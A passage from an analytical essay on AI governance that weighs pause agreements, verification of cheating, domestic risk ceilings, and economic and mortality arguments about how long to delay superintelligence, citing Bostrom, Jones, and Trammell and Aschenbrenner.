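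Deterring a country from cheating is also easier than stopping one that cheats anyway. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to deter cheating, because the prospect of a renewed race makes it unattractive. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. That may be acceptable if success would bring a temporary advantage, but it is a thin safety margin if the secret project could cross a threshold that nobody survives.

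An agreement that stopped computation from growing would keep that growth from shortening the response time, though better algorithms still could. This favours pauses that also limit chips and research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Verified safety research in both countries also helps by making cooperation more valuable. In one example, it extends the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

In the model, the design of a domestic limit can matter as much as its strictness. If the other country is racing, a risk ceiling in the leading country alone lowers that country's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late on, when both countries have dangerous systems, which gives the less careful rival more time to cause a catastrophe. Minimum shares for safety and customers spread the delay more evenly, and one version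 lowers the world's risk to 41%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes.

### The costs of waiting

Even a pause that everyone obeys has a downside. Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers pausing from the standpoint of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would give everyone a very long life, so that people who die before it arrives miss nearly all the life they could have had. If building it now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, waiting a year is worthwhile for people now alive only if it brings the risk below about 9.3%.

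How long they should wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. If safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, they should wait about two and a half years, until the risk is about 0.7%. If research is a tenth as productive, they should wait nearly four years and accept a risk of almost 7%. If it is a hundredth as productive, they should not wait at all. These figures are illustrative and are not Bostrom's. In the first two cases, they should wait longer than Amodei's year or two, so even this impatient standard can support pacing, though hardly a halt of several decades.

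The result depends on counting only people alive now and on expecting superintelligence to save them. As with the proposed cap on training, counting future generations favours a longer wait. Medicine might also advance a long way without superintelligence, in which case even people alive today would lose less by waiting.

Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire. If unused computing power builds up, AI may advance very quickly once the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that this rapid advance can instead reduce the danger, because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model. In its scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. But this result assumes that a rapid series of advances is no more dangerous than a slow one. People who fear that fast progress will lead to a loss of control would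 reject this assumption, and they have the better case, since testing and correcting each model takes time.

The economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when the economic growth that AI brings is worth its existential risk. Much depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, becoming permanently ten times richer would justify accepting up to a 28% risk of extinction, and becoming a thousand times richer up to 54%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, those figures fall to 13% and 14%, and no amount of wealth could justify a 15% risk.

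The second assumption seems closer to how most people feel about extreme wealth, but extra years of healthy life may lose their value more slowly than extra money does. The strongest reason to accept a large risk from AI is therefore the medicine it might bring, which leads back to Bostrom's question of how many people would die waiting for it. Even very large gains would not justify hurrying if a temporary pause could cut the risk enough.

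Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can lower the total risk if standing still is dangerous. Nuclear war and pandemics are plausible examples of dangers that continue while technology stands still. If civilisation faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year until it develops a technology that removes the danger, and that takes a hundred years, its chance of survival is 61%. Doubling the pace of progress would shorten the wait to fifty years and raise the chance of survival to 78%.

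The argument for faster progress assumes that most of the danger comes from time spent in the dangerous period, and that the state that follows is safe. If the danger comes from the advances themselves, doubling the pace gains nothing, and if hurried advances are more dangerous, it makes survival less likely. The argument also treats progress as a single path, whereas in Gan's model a regulator can move computation from capability to safety. Speeding up protective technology could shorten the dangerous period without bringing the AI threshold closer. Faster AI progress shortens a dangerous period only if people are going to enter it anyway, and those who want to stop well short of the threshold propose not to enter it.
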